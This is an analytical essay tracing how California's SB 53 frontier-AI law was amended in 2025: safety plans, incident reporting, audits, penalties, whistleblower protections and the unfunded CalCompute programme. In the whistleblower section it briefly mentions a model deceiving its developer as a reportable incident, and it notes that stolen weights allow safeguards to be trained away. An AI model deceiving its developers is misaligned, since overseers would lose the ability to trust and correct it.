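Between July and September 2025, legislators cut back SB 53's safety rules and left CalCompute almost untouched. Economic Security California Action therefore seems to have done better than the two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But some of the deleted safety provisions had come from the Assembly's privacy committee, not the sponsors, and CalCompute passed without funding.

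### The changes, provision by provision

The table starts in July, when Wiener added the safety rules, because the April bill had only its whistleblower and CalCompute sections. It compares his text of 8 July and the privacy committee's additions of 16 July with the enacted law. The July columns follow the committee's analysis for its hearing that month. The enacted column follows its September analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), which summarises the final text.

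| Provision | Wiener's text, 8 July | Committee's additions, 16 July | Enacted law | Who argued for it in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required, in "specific detail" | Danger thresholds; whether the developer can shut a model down | Required, in general terms; thresholds stayed, shutdown disclosure went | All three sponsors; the committee for its additions |
| Report on each new model | Results of risk assessments; reasons for any release that poses a catastrophic risk | Reasons for every release | Summaries of results, without the reasons | Secure AI Project |
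| Incident reports | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model | Within 24 hours if lives are in danger; first crossing of a danger threshold | Both deadlines stayed; thefts count only if someone is hurt; threshold reports went | Secure AI Project; the committee for its additions |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | No major change | Confidential summaries for the state | Secure AI Project |
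| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None | The committee |
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue must also exceed $100 million | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | The committee, citing Anthropic's proposal |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat | $1 million | The committee |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | No major change | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | All three sponsors |
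| CalCompute | 14-member consortium, if funded | No major change | Same | Mainly Economic Security California Action |

A danger threshold is the point at which a developer considers a model capable enough to need extra safeguards.

The sponsors had not publicly asked for the audit requirement that the bill lost. The Secure AI Project did not request audits in its July letter, although two of the three sponsors had backed them in SB 1047. The committee's staff argued for audits, noting that New York's legislature had just passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, with an audit requirement, and that the California governor's Working Group had recommended outside assessment. They compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. Because few firms could yet do such audits, the committee delayed the requirement until 2030.

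The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the late-August amendments removed it, along with the $100 million revenue threshold. Transformer concluded that enforcement now relied more on "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its own safety plan would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

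The law kept other committee additions, including the 24-hour deadline, the danger thresholds and yearly anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints. The committee also halved the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk, from 100 to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from, and his spokesman later said, "We had to pick a number." The San Francisco Public Press dated the change to 5 September, but the committee's July analysis already lists it among the amendments that Wiener had accepted.

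The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the July version had reserved the $10 million fine for a repeat offence of knowingly creating a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first offence of that kind could cost a company $1 million. The middle of the three tiers went up to $100,000. In the lowest, an unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of up to $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it.

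The enacted law caps fines at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. The maximum is unchanged for a first offender that knowingly creates a serious danger, but for a repeat offender it fell to a tenth of its earlier level. The maximum for a minor violation rose, and in September the trade associations complained about a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error".

The higher revenue threshold also had mixed effects. In the committee's July version, a company with a very large model but revenue below $100 million had no duties, whereas the enacted law gives it the basic duties of every frontier developer. A company with revenue between $100 million and $500 million went from full duties to basic ones. The civil penalty that the committee describes applies only to large frontier developers, so the duties of smaller ones have weaker enforcement. The Public Press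 counted five companies above the limits for both model size and revenue: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

### What the safety groups had defended and lost

The Secure AI Project's losses are the easiest to trace because it defended particular clauses in its July letter. One required a developer to explain why it had decided to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The committee extended this clause to every release, but it does not appear in the final list of what a developer must publish. The project had also welcomed the Attorney General's power to redefine a large developer. That role went to the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the legislature each year.

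The rule on stolen models was probably a more serious loss. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them can run the model. In July, the bill required developers to report any unauthorised access to the weights. After the 5 September amendments, it required a report only if the access caused death or bodily injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, criticised the gap and said that New York's bill had closed it.

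Woodside nevertheless defended the law as "evidence-generating policy", as his organisation had in its July letter. The final text partly achieves that aim. The published plans and yearly incident figures should help, but companies no longer have to report a theft that hurts nobody, even though such thefts are the kind of early evidence that could guide a later law.

Encode had argued in July that the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, and the final version kept almost all of this part. A large developer can face a fine for ignoring its own safety plan. It can also face one for misleading the public about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and with good reason.

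SB 53 may also have weakened the safety groups' position outside California. The sponsors had presented it as a first step, but some companies treated it as the most that other states should require. In the months after the signing, OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reported that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with wording close to SB 53. The legislators who wrote the bill resisted and kept stronger accountability provisions, and Hochul signed the result in December 2025.

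### The dispute over whistleblowers

In the July text, a whistleblower could be any employee, or a contractor, freelancer, unpaid adviser or board member whose work involved catastrophic risk. Another clause stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assessed such risks. The September amendments limited the protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The committee's staff pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, no longer had any protection under the bill.

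Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified for the protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies. He also said Encode had weighed the developers' fears for their trade secrets and reputations.

This is a reasonable argument for limiting the numbers, but it does not explain why the law excludes contractors who do the same safety work as employees. A contractor who tests whether a model can help build a weapon may know as much about the danger as an employee who runs the same tests. A developer might answer that contractors also work for its competitors, though Gandhi did not say so. The exclusion matters because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press.

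Two early supporters regretted the change. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, said her organisation found the narrower scope "concerning" and favoured the broadest possible definition. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns for transparency, had supported the bill partly for its whistleblower rules. She said it was "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California ever passed.

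The Public Press also objected that SB 53 protects employees only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if they foresee a catastrophe. It went further in its comparison of whistleblower laws, saying that the law gives no protection before harm occurs, but the text of SB 53 does not support this.

The confusion comes from the term "critical safety incident", which the law uses in two ways. It determines which events a developer must report to the state, and three of its four kinds do require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In the whistleblower section, the term determines only which employees qualify: those whose job is to address the risk of such incidents.

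A different test covers what those employees may disclose. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. Neither ground requires that anyone has been hurt. The standard is reasonable belief, although Rosenberg said that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" and demonstrable proof.

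Suppose a security engineer at a large developer learns that someone has copied a model's weights, but nobody has been hurt. The company has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The engineer would still be protected from retaliation for going to the Attorney General if she reasonably believed the thief could use the model to cause a mass-casualty attack, or if the company had ignored the security practices in its published plan. SB 53 would not protect a contractor who reported the same theft.

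The Public Press had a stronger case about how much the law leaves out. If an engineer believed that a model might kill ten people, the danger would fall below the threshold of 50, and SB 53 would protect her only if the company had also broken the law's disclosure rules. The July text had required only that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk, so the added words made protection harder to get. New York already protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", even if it isn't catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees in any job who report a violation of state or federal law, which would probably include a violation of SB 53.

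When asked about this in November 2025, Wiener told the Public Press, "I think it would be before or after" the harm. He was right, but only about the employees and dangers that the final text covers.

### Why CalCompute survived

The pattern in the table could reflect a trade in which the safety groups accepted weaker rules on condition that CalCompute stayed in the bill, and Economic Security California Action kept campaigning for the bill in return. Such a trade would make sense only if someone had threatened CalCompute or if Economic Security California Action had threatened to leave, and there is no public sign of either.

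Industry's objections, in contrast, are on record. In July the committee printed more than five pages of a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations, and a shorter letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Neither objected to CalCompute, and the printed parts of the trade associations' September letter do not mention it. Also in September, Transformer called the cluster "uncontroversial, but likely unfeasible".

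The companies had little reason to fight CalCompute. It imposed no duties on them, and the state would spend nothing on it until a later vote. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have objected to a public competitor in cloud computing, but the bill only commissioned a plan for one. Smaller companies might have welcomed CalCompute, so the companies' silence could have meant approval or indifference.

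Companies and their trade associations pressed Wiener on the safety rules. According to the Public Press, Politico reported in July that he had written to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that he was negotiating with industry opponents before the Assembly Appropriations Committee's vote. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, also citing Politico, said the industry was partly responsible for a late change that spared companies from disclosing more detailed information. Transformer heard that companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office, not in public.

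Comparing the trade associations' July letter with the enacted law shows how far their requests succeeded.

| Request in July | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Done: "dangerous capability" became part of "catastrophic risk" |
| Exclude publicly available information | Done, if the information is available in substantially similar form |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to change who is covered | Done: the Department of Technology advises and the legislature decides |
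| Require less detail in published safety plans | Done |
| Let developers use existing model cards | Mostly done: a model card that contains the required information is enough |
| Punish false statements only if intentional or reckless | Partly done: reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Cover contractors without calling them employees | Contractors lost their cover |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct a violation | Refused |
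| Base the rules on a model's risk, not its developer's size | Refused |
| Exempt developers from responsibility for changes others make to their models | Not granted in the form requested |

The associations got much of what they wanted on definitions and disclosure, but much less on enforcement and scope. In September they thanked Wiener for his amendments but still refused to support the bill unless he changed it further. Where an amendment matches a request in an earlier letter, the match may be a coincidence, or the governor's office, which took part in the talks, may have wanted the same change.

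The final text removed contractors altogether, which went further than the trade associations had asked. Their letter objected to calling contractors employees and suggested the term "covered person" for both groups. A company may have privately asked for the removal, but nobody has publicly taken responsibility for it.

Industry put pressure on the safety rules and had no interest in CalCompute. That is enough to explain why the rules shrank and CalCompute survived, even if the sponsors made no trades with each other. Gandhi's account supports this, since he described the whistleblower change as a compromise with AI developers, not with another sponsor. The sponsors may have agreed privately not to object to one another's losses, but such an agreement would have had little effect on the text.

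### CalCompute without money

After SB 53 was signed, CalCompute still needed an appropriation. A month later, in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that governments would have to build new public infrastructure and probably subsidise commercial providers too. SB 53 requires a fully owned platform, which makes subsidising commercial providers harder in California.

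By mid-May 2026, the state had not appointed the consortium because the legislature had not provided the money, according to the website of the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the programme. The coalition was lobbying for an appropriation, taking applications from people seeking its nomination for the 14 seats, and doing its own research on the seven subjects that the official report must cover. It is unclear whether the coalition has any relationship with Economic Security California Action.

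This left little time, since the consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. Even if the legislature had provided the money when the budget year began in July 2026, three authorities would still have had to choose the members, leaving them less than six months to write the report. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 budget included the money, or whether the consortium was appointed or delivered a report before the end of the year. Missing the deadline would not necessarily end the programme, because the law makes it conditional on an appropriation rather than a date, but the legislature would probably need to set a new deadline.

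In November 2026, CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported that California's community colleges were asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California, the law's preferred home for CalCompute, was considering something similar but had made no formal proposal. Its San Diego campus already ran its own AI platform and had shared parts of it with other campuses.

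These projects would give students and staff cheaper and more private alternatives to commercial chatbots. CalCompute was meant to provide computing power for research and for startups outside the universities, so neither replaces the other. They could still compete for the same state money and technical staff. But a university system that already runs its own AI infrastructure might be a better host for CalCompute.

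Economic Security California Action got CalCompute, the provision it cared about most, with its wording nearly intact, but as of May 2026 the provision had produced no consortium or computers. Being in the same bill as the safety rules protected CalCompute only until Newsom signed the bill. When the group later sought another vote, the safety groups no longer wanted anything from it in return.

### The sponsors after SB 53

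At a press event on 10 November 2025, shortly after announcing his run for Congress, Wiener said he had no immediate plans to update SB 53. To reopen the law in 2026, the three sponsors would therefore have needed a different author, or Wiener would have had to change his mind.

Two AI auditing bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law in September 2026. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 was one of several auditing proposals that her committee had cited in July 2025. The safety groups had an obvious interest in both bills because SB 53 had lost its own audit provisions. It is unclear whether Encode, the Secure AI Project or Economic Security California Action supported either bill, or whether all three have sponsored another bill together.
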